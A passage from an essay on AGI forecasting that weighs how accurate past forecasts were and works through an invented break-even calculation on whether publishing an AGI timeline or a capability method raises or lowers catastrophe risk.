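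These scores don't show that AGI is near, because a forecaster can predict test results correctly but misjudge how relevant they are to AGI. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd chose which forecasts to score after he knew the outcomes, though he included his own failures. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* highlights only one large miss, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had ignored the trend, and others had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores.

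Todd's comparison shows that cautious forecasts about AI have not necessarily been accurate. An official who dismissed the fast forecasts of early 2025 as hype and trusted the superforecasters would have been less well prepared for 2026. People who predicted progress would be slower than it was also seem to have faced few consequences. When the forecasts in "AI 2027" were revised to later dates, newspapers reported the change as a retreat, while a survey median that was wrong by almost three decades received little coverage.

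That contrast is only an anecdote about press coverage. There is much less evidence on how audiences react to missed forecasts than on the forecasts themselves. Menon and Zhang studied how people respond when they first hear a date, but didn't follow anyone over time. A researcher could test fairly cheaply whether a missed forecast makes people distrust later warnings. One group would be told that a forecaster's most likely year had passed without AGI, and another that the same forecaster had given it only a 28% chance by then. Both would then be asked how far they would trust the next warning.

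### A break-even calculation

An invented example can show how the two sides' claims fit together. Ruth, the forecaster from earlier, is deciding whether to publish her table. All the numbers here are illustrative, and none comes from a study. She assumes that:

- her forecast would attract enough money to bring AGI forward by 10 days;
- each extra year of preparation before AGI lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point;
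- a law requiring outside tests would lower it by 5 points if it were in force in time;
- her forecast would raise the chance of having that law in time by 0.8 points.

Publishing adds 1 × 10/365, or about 0.027 percentage points, of risk. It also removes 0.008 × 5, or 0.040 points, so it lowers the risk by 0.013 points overall. Ruth breaks even if her forecast raises the chance of the law by 0.027/5, or about 0.55 percentage points.

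Fairly small changes to her assumptions reverse the answer.

| Change to one assumption | Effect of publishing on the risk |
|---|---|
| None | Down 0.013 points |
| AGI comes 20 days sooner instead of 10 | Up 0.015 |
| The law lowers the risk by only 2 points | Up 0.011 |
| The forecast also makes rivals less careful, adding 0.02 points | Up 0.007 |
| Her date passes without AGI, and the backlash makes the law 0.2 points *less* likely overall | Up 0.037 |
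| Chip supply limits progress, so AGI comes only 2 days sooner | Down 0.035 |
| An extra year lets careless rivals catch up, adding 0.5 points instead of removing 1 | Down 0.054 |

In the last row, bringing AGI forward reduces the danger, so publishing would be worthwhile even if nobody passed a law. Someone who expects AGI to cure diseases would also count its arriving 10 days earlier as a benefit, which this calculation leaves out.

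Publishing a mechanism is harder to justify. If Ruth's neglected memory method works and publishing it would bring AGI forward by 100 days, she would need to raise the chance of the law by about 5.5 percentage points to break even. The technical details seem unlikely to raise it that much more than the table alone would.

For the table's figure of 0.55 points to be right, about one in every 180 people who published forecasts like Ruth's would have to make the difference between having the law and not having it. That isn't an absurd hope, but the effect is far too small to measure with the methods described here. To detect a change of 0.55 points in public support for a law, an experiment would need about 130,000 people in each group, and Menon and Zhang had about 610. Even a reliable rise in support would not show that a legislature was more likely to pass the law.
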